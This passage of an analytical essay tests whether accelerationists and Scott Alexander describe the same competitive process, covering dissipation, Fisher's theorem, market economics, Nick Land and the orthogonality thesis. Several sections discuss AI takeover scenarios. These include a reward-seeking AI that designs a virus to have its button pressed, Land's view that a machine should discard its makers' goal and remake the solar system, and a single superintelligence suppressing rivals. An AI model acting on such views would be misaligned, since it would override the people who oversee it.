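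Living things don't always work better when they dissipate more, either. Baiesi and Maes modeled kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells. Its efficiency peaked at a fuel concentration of about 3.5 millimoles per liter and fell as they raised the concentration toward 10. In their model of a body clock, more dissipation made the rhythm less regular over part of the range. In *Entropy and Frenesy*, Maes (2026) argued that the ease of movement between states, which he calls frenesy, selects which structure a system adopts.

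Some physicists think that nature tends to produce entropy as fast as it can. The best evidence is a calculation by Garth Paltridge, who assumed that the Earth's atmosphere does this and got temperatures close to the measured ones. But *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), which favors the idea, says that precise experimental tests are still lacking. In the systems that *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production* (2025) analyzes, the steady state never reaches the maximum rate.

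*A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) contains a more careful version of the founders' claim. In this version, selection favors the history that dissipates most in total, so a system may dissipate less for a while if this leads to an innovation that lets it dissipate far more later. That would fit the long, slow beginnings of life and industry, but the claim is hard to test because any period of low dissipation could turn out to be preparation for a later burst.

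The founders could welcome the point about speed. If physics leaves the pace open, people can change it, and new technology works rather like a match or a catalyst. But the same point removes their reason for expecting "greater and smarter civilizations" in particular, because a forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the forest did. Whether the forest grows or burns depends on barriers, which in human affairs include costs, habits and laws.

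### From molecules to companies

The step from dissipation to evolution relies on another of England's results, an inequality from 2013. It is usually read as a universal link between the entropy a replicator produces in copying itself and the rates at which it multiplies and decays:

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(growth rate ÷ decay rate)

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such link exists. By "decay" England meant that a replicator turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. When Kolchinsky extended the inequality to n replicators, the right-hand side gained a ln n term, which grows without limit, so each copy would have to produce infinite entropy. Real replicators can instead break down into different waste products, which makes copying and decay separate processes, and no general law ties the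 speeds of these processes to the entropy they produce.

Even a valid inequality of this kind would only set a minimum on the energy a replicator must dissipate, and dissipating more than that would not in itself be an advantage. If two bacteria take up sugar at the same rate, the one that turns more of it into offspring and less into heat will spread. Evolution needs things that reproduce and pass on traits that affect how well they reproduce, and England has said that something could harvest energy very well without being able to reproduce. Perunov and colleagues argue that the thermodynamic and Darwinian accounts coincide once a system consists of replicators, but this makes them two descriptions of the same success and doesn't show that the biggest energy user wins.

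Intelligence is an advantage when it finds more resources than it uses. The founders go further and expect "higher forms of intelligence" to have the advantage in general. Bacteria have done well for billions of years without brains, so this can't be true in every environment. It is more plausible for companies, because a company that understands its market better than its rivals can often take their customers.

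Companies meet the conditions for evolution only roughly. They differ, some grow faster, and successful practices spread when rivals copy them or hire away the people who know them. But, as Ricón points out, the people who run companies can also change course. Economists still apply the replicator equation to firms. *Levels of structural change* (2020), a study of Chinese industry, does this and defines a firm's fitness as its realized growth. The definition is sensible, but it leaves out whether the firm benefited anyone. The founders add usefulness when they write that resources typically go to organizations that are useful to civilization. The replicator equation doesn't support this addition, which amounts to assuming tight coupling.

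The claim that capitalism is a form of intelligence is stronger than it may sound. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though few of them have heard of the mine. Selection also resembles learning mathematically. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that the same algebra describes how natural selection changes gene frequencies and how engineers train neural networks. Both processes trace success or failure to the parts responsible and then change those parts.

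A process that learns in this way gets better at whatever earns a high score. Engineers choose the score when they train a neural network. In a market, the score is growth, so the market learns what makes firms grow, which can include satisfying customers, fooling them or lobbying the government.

### Fisher's theorem

To argue that variance is valuable, the founders cite a theorem that the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of any population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so a population improves faster when its members differ more in fitness.

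Fisher's own claim was narrower. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, explains that Fisher split the change in average fitness into a part that natural selection causes directly and a part caused by changes in the environment, which for Fisher included competitors and the rest of the gene pool. The theorem covers only the first part, the increase due to selection with the environment held fixed, which equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fisher insisted that he had never written about the total change in average fitness.

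"Additive" variance is the part of the variance that comes from each gene's average effect. For example, shops might be either cheap or expensive and either plain or luxurious, with a quarter of them in each combination. Cheap plain shops and expensive luxurious ones grow by a factor of 1.10 a year, and the others by 1.00. Growth varies between shops, but neither low prices nor luxury raises it on average, so the additive variance is zero. If each new shop copies its prices from one shop and its style from another, selection doesn't raise average growth, which stays at 1.05.

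Now suppose that each firm has a single trait that its successors copy faithfully, so all the variance in fitness counts. Half the market belongs to firms that grow by a factor of 1.00 each round and half to firms that grow by a factor of 1.10. Average fitness is 1.05. Each kind of firm is 0.05 away from the average, so the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025.

After one round, $100 of slow firms is still $100, while $100 of fast firms has become $110. The fast firms' share has risen from 50 percent to 110/210, or 52.4 percent, and average fitness is now 0.476 × 1.00 + 0.524 × 1.10, or about 1.0524. The increase is about 0.0024, slightly less than the variance of 0.0025, because when growth happens in separate rounds, the increase equals the variance divided by average fitness, and 0.0025 / 1.05 is 0.00238. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) includes this division in its statement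 of the theorem.

Again, the calculation is the same whether the fast firms are more useful or more deceptive. To distinguish these cases, the example also needs the customer's gain from each sale, after subtracting the price. Suppose the gain from a slow firm's sale is $5. The gain from a fast firm's sale is $8 if the firm is more useful and only $2 if it is more deceptive.

| | Fast firms are more useful | Fast firms are more deceptive |
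|---|---|---|
| Growth factors | 1.00 and 1.10 | 1.00 and 1.10 |
| Variance in fitness | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Average fitness, before and after | 1.05, then 1.0524 | 1.05, then 1.0524 |
| Average value to customers, before and after | $6.50, then $6.57 | $3.50, then $3.43 |

The Price equation, which Frank derives from the same algebra as Fisher's theorem, covers the last row. If the firms themselves don't change, the average value to customers changes by the covariance between growth and value, divided by average growth. Here the covariance is 0.075 when the fast firms are useful and −0.075 when they are deceptive, so the average rises or falls by about 7 cents. The covariance measures coupling. Competition raises the value customers get when the firms that serve them better grow faster, and lowers it when those firms grow more slowly. The founders' argument works only if the covariance is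 positive, and Fisher's theorem doesn't determine its sign.

More variance is also not always better. If sabotage cut the slow firms' growth factor to 0.90, the variance would be four times as large and average fitness would rise about four times as fast, from 1.00 to 1.01, but it would still be lower than in the original example. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) proves a version of the theorem that holds for almost any self-replicating things, including firms, and concludes that variance may not cause "progress" but "does cause change".

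Selection also reduces variance. After fifty rounds the fast firms hold more than 99 percent of the market, the variance has fallen from 0.0025 to about 0.00008, and average fitness can never exceed 1.10 unless someone invents a better kind of firm. This supports the founders' wish to protect experiments. But the usual textbook form of the theorem, according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, assumes no mutations, so it leaves out invention, which is what accelerationists most admire about markets.

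The neglected second part of Fisher's theorem, the change in the environment, helps the founders even less. Fisher thought that improvements by natural selection are usually offset because competitors improve too. In a market of fixed size, the fast firms can grow only by taking customers from others. Their growth factor would fall from 1.048 in the first round to 1.045 in the second, because more of their rivals would be fast as well, and the average would be exactly 1 in both. The theorem the founders chose therefore leads to Alexander's complaint that gains cancel out. The founders can correctly answer that the economy isn't a market of fixed size, but then they need to explain why it grows, and Andreessen offers an explanation.

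### Andreessen's economic argument

Andreessen recognizes three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can drive growth forever. Markets then direct technology toward what people want, because a buyer and a seller trade only if both expect to gain.

Suppose a company finds a way to make a $600 washing machine for $400. Each buyer then has $200 left to spend on something else, and other companies hire people and buy machines to provide it. Some of those companies find cheaper methods too, and the cycle repeats. Andreessen thinks this loop, the techno-capital machine, need never end because human wants are endless. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of its economic value,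 while everyone else gets the other 98 percent.

Unlike Fisher's theorem, the techno-capital argument explains where gains come from. It also gives a reason to expect growth and usefulness to go together, since customers can refuse to buy. That reason holds only if customers can tell what they are getting, as with the baker's bread, and if the trade hurts no one else, unlike the fish farming in Alexander's lake. Nordhaus's figure doesn't support the argument where either condition fails, because it describes how the gains from innovation are divided and does not show that every profitable innovation produces a gain.

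Andreessen's claim about jobs is weaker. He writes that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading, guarantees high employment whatever technology can do. If a machine makes 100 meals or 100 shirts an hour and a person makes one meal or two shirts, the person can make shirts and trade them for up to two meals an hour instead of one. So there is always something worth trading, but the principle does not guarantee that two meals an hour will pay the rent, especially if the machine's owners want the same land. Whether wages stay high enough depends on facts about machines and prices that the principle does not determine.

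### The rise in living standards

The best evidence for the manifesto is historical. In one of its epigraphs, Marian Tupy writes that material life changed so little for most of the past that a person born in Sumer in 4000 BC would have found the tools and work of England in 1066 quite familiar. Then, from the eighteenth century on, many people's standard of living rose sharply. Andreessen claims that by 2019 the world had more jobs, higher wages and higher material living standards than ever before. He offers no data for this, but hardly anyone who studies the period disputes that people now live far longer and eat far better than their ancestors did in 1700.

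Any account of competition has to explain why ordinary people in country after country became richer over about three centuries, while firms competed hard, technology kept improving, and critics kept predicting ruin. This would be very strange if competition mostly destroyed what people value. The record also favors the manifesto over the *Notes*, since people got rich by selling things to other people, not by maximizing entropy.

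It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to markets. Andreessen lists starvation and pandemics among the problems technology has solved, the first through the Green Revolution and the second through vaccines. Governments and charities paid for much of the work on both. He could reply that markets produced the wealth that paid for it, as he writes elsewhere in the manifesto. On that account, markets raised living standards together with institutions that don't compete for profit, which is a narrower claim than saying that competition did it.

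The record also comes from centuries when firms needed people as workers and customers, so it is much weaker evidence about an economy where machines do most of the work.

### Who the machine is for

Andreessen thinks the techno-capital machine is good because of what it does for people. He writes of the machine, "It serves us", and believes that people are and always will be the masters of technology. He hopes for 50 billion people or more, on Earth and later on other planets. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 conversation that their firm reposted, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) discuss how technology can improve the quality of life and help marginalized communities.

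Andreessen gives little reason for the word "always". People can each control their own tools without controlling what the tools do together, as with the fish farmers' filters. His forecast holds only if machines obey their owners and competition among those owners keeps rewarding what people want.

The founders of e/acc don't make this promise. They expect intelligence to need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars, and they want to speed up the technologies that would make this possible. Most of the free energy within reach of a spacefaring civilization lies outside the Earth, where human bodies do badly. Having "no particular allegiance" to biology need not mean hostility to people, just as someone can have no particular allegiance to their own nationality and still wish their compatriots well. The founders expect advanced minds to be conscious, and if a mind in a computer could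 think, love and suffer as a person does, it is hard to see why its material should make its life worth less. The founders also point out that humans would not exist if every earlier species had been able to prevent its descendants from changing.

That is a reasonable case for welcoming new kinds of minds, but a weaker one for letting competition decide which of them exist, because existing people would have no protection if they turned out to be less competitive. Many earlier species, including the Neanderthals, mostly died out rather than turning into something better, while their relatives prospered.

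Andreessen names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, so he evidently sees the founders as allies. As long as machines make people richer, he and the founders can agree on nearly every policy. They would disagree about a machine-run company that sold only to other machines and grew by 10 percent a year using land and electricity that people used to have. The founders might welcome that company. For Andreessen, the techno-capital machine would no longer be working for people, and his own argument for acceleration would then support slowing it down.

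## Nick Land's case for siding with the process

Nick Land would not slow the machine down even then. Unlike Andreessen, he has never thought it worked for people. Like Alexander, he expects competition to override human values, but he doesn't object. The strong form of the agreement claim should hold for Land and Alexander if it holds for anyone, because they seem to make the same forecast and judge it in opposite ways.

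### Capitalism as an emerging intelligence

Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, distinguishes negative feedback from positive feedback. Negative feedback corrects changes, as a thermostat does to keep a room at the same temperature. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. Land thinks capitalism works in the second way, because trade pays for industry, industry produces more to trade, and each round speeds up the next. Andreessen describes much the same loop with his cheaper washing machines, but his loop runs on human wants, whereas Land's has no purpose except its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master."

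Land also believes that this circuit is an artificial intelligence. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* quotes a 1993 essay in which he called the history of capitalism an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from its enemy's resources. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* traces the idea partly to Kant and to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Taken literally, the idea requires causes that run backward in time. A more ordinary version is that people build markets and machines for their own reasons and end up with a system that depends on them less and less.

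Land goes further than the e/acc founders, who claim that capitalism is a form of intelligence. According to *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, he means that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same thing by definition. Because this is a definition, it can't turn out to be false, but it also can't predict anything. Land argues similarly against left-wing accelerationists, who want faster technology without capitalism. He answers that anything able to keep speeding society up is by nature capital. A socialist economy that outgrew its rivals would therefore count as capital, but this doesn't show whether such an economy could exist.

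His record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1995 he told the Guardian that the signs pointed to a really big upheaval in 1996. He and his colleagues hoped that the internet would dissolve personal identity, but Facebook later asked people for their real names. After Donald Trump's return to office, he admitted to Compact that this was not the near future he had foreseen. He did better on AI. In "Meltdown" he preferred neural networks, which learn from examples, to programs that engineers write rule by rule, and neural networks later became the dominant approach. He was right about how people would build AI, but that doesn't show that AI will discard them.

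### Gnon and the missed turn

Gnon is Land's name for selection treated as a lawgiver. Land admires both science and markets because a failed experiment or a bankruptcy settles a dispute that argument might prolong forever. In Alexander's summary of the political side, Land thinks that modern societies defy natural law when, for instance, they spend resources on people who could never survive on their own, and that societies that do too much of this decline and fall.

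In one of his blog posts, Land writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He means that eyes, hands and brains exist because countless creatures with worse ones died. He infers that whatever escapes selection will decay. He is partly right, since fish that live in dark caves lose their sight over many generations. But people can deliberately maintain what selection no longer maintains, as they do when they wear glasses to correct poor eyesight.

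Alexander replies in *Meditations on Moloch* that Gnon is Moloch under another name. A civilization that obeys Gnon may last a little longer, but it earns no loyalty from him. He gives the example of wasps that lay their eggs inside a paralyzed caterpillar, which the young then eat alive. Neither the process that produced those wasps nor the one that shapes societies is guided by the welfare of those it affects. Alexander accepts that a society that ignores competition altogether may collapse, but one that gives in completely may survive as something like Sparta, murderous and miserable.

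Alexander then says that Land has gone 99.9 percent of the way to the truth and "missed the very last turn", the orthogonality thesis. He doesn't argue for the thesis there, and the remark could mean two things. If Alexander means that a superintelligence need not share human values, Land already agrees. Land expects it to do as it likes, and he thinks our being doomed is no argument against that prediction. If Alexander means that the winner might care about something pointless, such as paper clips, then Land disagrees with him about the facts.

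Land's comments on another thought experiment show that he doesn't side with every winner. In it, an AI answers questions, and its makers reward it by pressing a button. The AI designs a virus that turns the Earth into equipment for pressing the button billions of times a second. Land advises the machine to ignore the button, improve its own mind and rebuild the solar system as a computer. People lose the Earth either way, so his preference has nothing to do with them. He thinks a machine devoted to getting a button pressed is wasting its intelligence.

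### The will-to-think

Writers on AI often use a story in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he opposes killing now and knows that he would kill people if he took it. A superintelligence that wanted paper clips would refuse to have its goal changed for the same reason, so it might never give up its first goal.

Land objects that this Gandhi has an easy decision, because he knows what the pill will do. In "Will-to-Think", an essay responding to a fellow blogger, not to Alexander, he imagines a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values, even radically. Gandhi can't know in advance how they would change, because he could follow the reasoning only after taking the pill. Land calls the desire to take it the will-to-think. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to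 doing the right thing, and answers no.

Land gives two reasons for siding with the process. The first is that anyone who tries to think the question through already relies on thought, so a person who refuses to side with the process has to distrust the faculty that led them to refuse. The second is that people who refuse will sooner or later lose to people who accept.

The first reason confuses Gandhi's present thinking with the thinking of whoever he would become. He can trust his own reasoning and, by using it carefully, conclude that he has no grounds for trusting a stranger. A patient about to have brain surgery can rationally ask whether she will still love her children afterward. Land also assumes that a more intelligent Gandhi would have better aims as well as better ways to achieve them. The orthogonality thesis denies this assumption, so the argument can't be used to refute the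 thesis.

A reader on LessWrong raised a simpler objection. Land calls the choice "Boolean", meaning yes or no, but Gandhi has other options. He could compare ways to become smarter and choose the one least likely to disturb his values. He could also study ethics first, to understand what preserving or subverting a value would mean. One reply was that studying ethics would change his values too. The reader answered that some people think hard about ethics, decide that there are no objective moral facts, and keep the values they had. Even if study changes Gandhi, he can take it in steps, look at each change and stop if he dislikes where he is heading, which he can't do with the pill.

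Another of Land's defenders argued that curiosity grows with intelligence, from a thermostat through a mosquito, a rat and a chimpanzee to a human being, and that we should be glad our ancestors didn't hold back to protect their own values. The pattern is suggestive, but rats, chimpanzees and humans inherited much of their curiosity from the same ancestors, so they are hardly independent evidence about machines.

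Land's second reason is better, and it fits Alexander's own reasoning. If others take the pill, Gandhi must take it too or fall behind, so the pill is a multipolar trap. Land considers this pressure a reason to join in, whereas Alexander wants a gardener because of it.

### What intelligence does to goals

Land's argument about the pill rests on a theory of where goals come from. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would also want to preserve itself, use resources efficiently and acquire more of them, because doing so helps achieve nearly any goal. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's much bolder claim that such drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land thinks nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating useful means. Parents' love for their children would be one example.

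Pollack finds this plausible as history but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if nature has no purpose for us, he may choose his own, such as promoting the health and happiness of human societies. He sees no reason to exchange a value for a different tool just because it began as a tool for spreading genes. Land dismisses such human attachments as "monkey business", while Pollack explicitly sides with them.

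Land also argues from past failures to fix goals. Evolution shaped human brains to spread genes, but people went on to invent contraception. Moses gave his people commandments but could not bind them in the long run. Land concludes that no one could tie a superintelligence to a fixed goal. Yudkowsky also cites evolution's failure, as a reason to fear that aligning AI will be hard. That failure is fair evidence that goals drift, but it doesn't show that they drift toward intelligence, since people with time and money to spare have taken up slot machines as well as mathematics.

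Part of the dispute comes from the wording of the orthogonality thesis. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that Bostrom claims only that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible "in principle", so a possible mind could still be very unlikely. Yudkowsky's stronger form is that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it.

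In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor rejects the strong form. She also rejects her best reconstruction of Land's view, that all goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Independent quantities are graphed at right angles, but she thinks intelligence and values lie at an oblique angle, so a change in one tends to shift the other without determining it.

Some of Taylor's reasons are simple. An animal without a fairly complex brain is unlikely to be social or to have a social animal's values, and one that can't do mathematics won't care about an elegant proof. Learning also changes the concepts in which a mind frames its goals. If you have plans for a house and then discover that it has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, you will have to change your plans, but knowing the new layout isn't enough to determine how. Taylor thinks a mind that revises its physics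 many times will have to adapt all its goals in this way.

Her case against convergence rests on the theory of ideal reasoning. Expected utility theory requires a mind's preferences to be consistent with one another, but a mind that wants paper clips can be as consistent as one that wants staples. Evidence also can't settle claims that no one can test. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore have some freedom in what to want and believe.

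Taylor describes the relation as "probably nearly Diagonal", which puts her closer to Land than to Yudkowsky, though she admits that "nearly" is unclear. A reader guessed that the angle was more like 60 degrees than 3. No one knows how to measure the angle, so the metaphor rules out the two extremes but little in between.

In the comments, one reader objected that if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which are ours, then aligning AI matters as much as ever. Taylor disagreed because she doubts that present human values could survive translation into a superintelligence's concepts. She would rather think about modest increases in intelligence than try to control the whole future. The objection still has force, because she grants that the outcome isn't fixed. If some possible futures are much closer than others to what people care about, even a small influence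 over which one happens is worth having.

### Whether selection favors minds that value intelligence

The argument continued in 2025, when the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace posted a selection of Land's essays on LessWrong. A critic there complained that Land never really engages with the orthogonality thesis. Drives such as self-preservation serve whatever goal a machine already has, so they don't show that it has no other goal. Land expects a superintelligence to see that its goal is stupid and drop it. But a machine that cares only about paper clips has no reason to care about being stupid, unless stupidity makes it produce fewer paper clips.

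In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, Lumpenspace (2026) tries to supply the missing step. The essay grants that intelligence doesn't imply kindness and that a brilliant paper-clip maximizer could exist, but argues that competition favors minds that value intelligence for its own sake. A machine that values paper clips has to keep translating its idea of a paper clip, which comes from human offices, into a physics that it keeps revising. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake avoid both burdens.

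The usual answer is that a paper-clip maximizer could do science and gather resources for as long as this was useful, and only then start making paper clips. Until then it would behave much like its rivals. Lumpenspace accepts this but maintains that the goal would still put the maximizer at some disadvantage. If so, the size of that disadvantage matters a great deal.

Suppose two machines of equal size spread through the galaxy. One has intelligence as its only goal and doubles in size every round. The other has the goal of making paper clips, and protecting that goal makes its growth factor 0.1 percent smaller. Hanson's figure of 10^70 atoms allows at most about 233 doublings, even starting from one atom. After 233 rounds, the second machine is 0.999^233, or about 0.79, times the size of the first, so it still has 44 percent of the galaxy. With a penalty of 5 percent, it would have less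 than a hundred-thousandth. Selection during the expansion therefore removes the paper-clip goal only if protecting it slows growth substantially, and no one has measured how much it does. A small penalty could still add up later if the machines kept fighting over the same matter.

A commenter questioned whether smarter minds win at all, arguing that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings. A world of small programs that copy themselves easily and adopt one another's methods might likewise favor huge numbers of simple ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That is probably true of ants, but bacteria have adapted fairly well to our antibiotics.

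Lumpenspace considers the crux to be another objection, that a machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once and could then suppress every rival. The reply is that such a ruler would still need intelligence to watch for threats, repair itself and control its descendants. But this shows only that the ruler would need intelligence, which a paper-clip maximizer could value merely as a means. An argument from competition is also least informative about a world where competition has ended.

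Unlike Land's definition of capital, this version of the argument could be tested and found wrong. Lumpenspace would count it as weaker if increasingly capable models kept their literal training goals while their understanding of the world changed, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments.

### Where Land and Alexander part

Alexander's argument supports Land more than his reply suggests. Competition removes art from the rats' island because art doesn't help a rat survive. By the same reasoning, competition among machines should remove a love of paper clips. Alexander's scenario of emulated minds follows the same logic, and Land predicts something similar for a competitive future. Land calls what is left intelligence and admires it, while Alexander thinks it may contain nothing worth having. Most of that disagreement is about values,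 but whether the survivors would think in a way Land could admire is a question of fact.

Alexander and Land disagree about the facts in the paper-clip ending. Alexander believes that a machine could understand everything and still want only paper clips, whereas Land believes that a machine that intelligent would outgrow the goal. So the strong form of the agreement claim fails even for Land, its best candidate. The weak form fits him well, because no amount of evidence would resolve one conflict of values between the two. If a brilliant machine replaced humanity and went on thinking forever, Alexander would mourn the people and Land would not.

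The depth of Land's disagreement with Alexander depends on what Land would do if he learned for certain that the process ends in paper clips. If he would want to stop it, his support depends on a forecast that it will end differently. If he would still side with it because it had won, his values are fundamentally different from Alexander's. His writing supports both readings, since the will-to-think is a loyalty to intelligence and Gnon is the authority of whatever wins. Triple Ampersand (2025) attacks the second position for treating what is destined as therefore justified.

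### Land's following in San Francisco

People who build and fund technology have become more interested in Land. In October 2025 Andreessen's firm released a podcast episode, Dell, Boyle and colleagues' *Monitoring the Situation #3*, that covered home batteries, the electric grid and who Nick Land is. Sobchak reports that people in Silicon Valley see him as an almost mythic figure. Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the industry and was not in regular contact with anyone there.

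VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a party welcoming Land to San Francisco. Wolf Tivy, the founder of Palladium Magazine, hosted it in a mansion that the reporter heard belonged to David Holz, the head of the image-generation company Midjourney. The guests included the musician Grimes and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin. Land took questions for about an hour on topics including simulation theory and cosmic despair. He was then joined on stage by Curtis Yarvin, whom he had never met, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with a monarch who has the powers of a chief executive. Land said he would still love to see the world break up into tiny states that try out new kinds of government, but he didn't think that was happening in the short term.

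A crowd like this is evidence of curiosity, and perhaps of a wish to meet the other guests, but not of a wish for human extinction. One guest told the reporter that philosophy was boring. Another, the podcaster Justin Murphy, complained that Land and Yarvin were always so negative when "We've got AI! We've got crypto! We've got power!" Murphy was counting AI as a victory for people like himself, which is much closer to Andreessen's view than to Land's.

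## Whether the two camps describe the same process

Land accepts much of Alexander's forecast and welcomes the outcome. Few other accelerationists do, so the claim that the two camps describe the same process depends mainly on what Andreessen and the founders of e/acc expect competition to do. The table compares Alexander's essay with Andreessen's manifesto and the e/acc founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their answers to the first four questions are similar, and the main disagreements are in the last four.

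| Question | Alexander's essay | The founders' notes | The manifesto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone steer the process? | No, everyone follows incentives | No, civilization is too complex to control from the top | No, the useful knowledge is spread among buyers and sellers |
| What survives? | Whatever competes best, at any cost | Whatever captures resources best | Whatever buyers choose |
| What does technology do? | Opens new ways to trade a value for an advantage | Helps civilization capture more energy | Makes more with less and speeds up further invention |
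| Do firms and states evolve? | Yes | Yes | Markets and ideas do, with little about states |
| Do the gains last? | Often not, because rivals match them | Yes, civilization keeps growing | Yes, both sides of a trade gain |
| Does winning always require people? | No, machines could replace them | No, minds will need other bodies to reach the stars | Yes, the machine runs on human wants |
| Will the winners be conscious? | Perhaps not | Yes | No answer |
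| One winner or many? | Either | Many | Many |

### The shared claims

Both camps think no one steers competition now, but Alexander thinks someone could. He compares institutions to rivers, which follow the terrain, though people can redirect them by digging canals. The founders think such control is practically impossible because officials see only part of a chaotic system and rely on models simple enough for a person to understand.

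Both also think that competition keeps whatever wins. Alexander defines a fit company as one that makes customers want to buy from it, and Andreessen could have written the same. But Alexander worries far more that companies will do this by manipulating people. He also doesn't always expect the ruthless to win. Near the end of his essay he describes Elua, a god of kindness and art whose enemies have a surprising number of accidents. In *When "Yang" Goes Wrong* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic on the character of its AI model Claude, reads this passage as suggesting that goodness has some power of its own, which people can trust a little.

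On technology, the two sides often describe different parts of the same change. Alexander observes that polluting the air to make products faster wasn't a problem until someone invented the steam engine. Andreessen observes that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a hundred years ago. The American population has roughly tripled since then, so the country emits much more, and the climate responds to the total. But Andreessen is right that each American now lives far better without emitting more.

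The overlap matters because both arguments depend on it. If competition didn't select winners, Alexander would have no reason to expect the rats to lose their art, and the founders would have no reason to trust markets over planners. The overlap therefore meets one of the two requirements of the weak form of the agreement claim. The other is a lasting conflict of values, which these shared claims can't establish.

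### Whether the gains cancel out

One of Alexander's examples is the two-income trap. Families compete for houses in good school districts, so both parents take jobs, and their extra money drives up prices until each family has about the same house it would have had on one income. But the second job also produces something, and the customers who buy it benefit. The same couple can therefore be caught in the kind of trap Alexander describes as they bid for a house, even though their work is part of the kind of trade Andreessen describes.

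Whole economies can combine the two as well. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year, and the share that goes into contests with no overall gain rises from 10 percent to 50 percent over fifty years. Total output is then 4.38 times as large, and the useful part has risen from 0.90 to 2.19 times the initial total. People have more than twice as much, even though half of what they produce is wasted. Waste would have to reach about 80 percent of output to cancel the gain. Alexander could truthfully say that the traps had become much worse, and Andreessen could truthfully say that life had become much better. Neither estimates how fast the wasteful share is growing.

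Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay doesn't distinguish well enough. The first occurs in situations like an arms race, where all the competitors would be better off if they stopped and so have a reason to make an agreement. He is fairly optimistic about this problem, because better technology may help people make promises that others can rely on. He worries more about the second, which is that some values lose because of what they are.

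His example is a being he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume. When locusts reach a galaxy, they might burn it up to travel 1 percent faster to the next one. Rivals who wanted to live in the galaxy could match the locusts' speed only by destroying it. Asking the locusts to slow down wouldn't help, since they like things as they are. Selection could also gradually push other minds toward valuing growth for its own sake.

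How much that 1 percent matters depends on whether the locusts and their rivals want the same territory, and on whether attackers in space can overpower defenders. If the two groups spread through separate regions, the locusts reach 1 percent farther and gain only about 3 percent more volume (1.01³ ≈ 1.03). If both are heading for the same empty galaxies, the locusts arrive first at every one, and if attackers can overpower defenders, they may also take the galaxies their rivals have already settled. A reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent, but wanted serious precautions in case defense in space proves difficult. So people can take the danger seriously and still make a much milder forecast than Alexander's.

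### Whether people stay necessary, and how many win

Alexander expects machines to replace workers in stages. Once a robot can do everything a person with an IQ of 80 can do, better and more cheaply, no one will have a reason to employ that person. The same will happen later at IQs of 120 and 180. Andreessen expects technology to increase the need for human work by widening the range of things people can usefully do, and he cites 300 years of history as proof that technology raises wages.

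Carlsmith is closer to Alexander on this question. In the talk he predicted that human labor would become "wildly uncompetitive" once AI could do everything people do. A few months later, in Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, he said his view on whether people could still find jobs had become more complicated, but he still expected labor's share of income to fall. He also warned against relying on the historical record, using the example of a process in which fish create bigger fish that then eat them. A middle-sized fish can be glad the process produced it and still have an excellent reason to stop there.

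People may still benefit without working, however. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith uses this example to show that machines could do all the labor while human values still determined what it was for. In that case Andreessen would be wrong about jobs but right that the machine serves people. But people would have to keep enough wealth or authority to direct the machines, and Alexander expects only a few owners to have that.

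The camps also disagree about how many winners there will be. Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies, and the founders want many different organizations to keep experimenting. Alexander thinks that one superintelligence might improve itself so quickly that it could suppress all competition for good. The disagreement depends on how AI ability grows. If every company's AI doubles in ability every six months, a company that starts six months late will always be half as capable as the leader. If instead the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader will have doubled four times after eleven and a quarter months. The latecomer won't have finished its first doubling, and the leader will be more than eight times as capable.

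Andreessen endorses Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that technological advances speed up further advances. This law makes Alexander's single winner more likely if a company can keep its advances to itself, but many companies can keep competing if rivals can copy those advances within weeks. Andreessen's manifesto assumes, without arguing for it, that rivals can copy them that quickly.

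### Competition between jurisdictions

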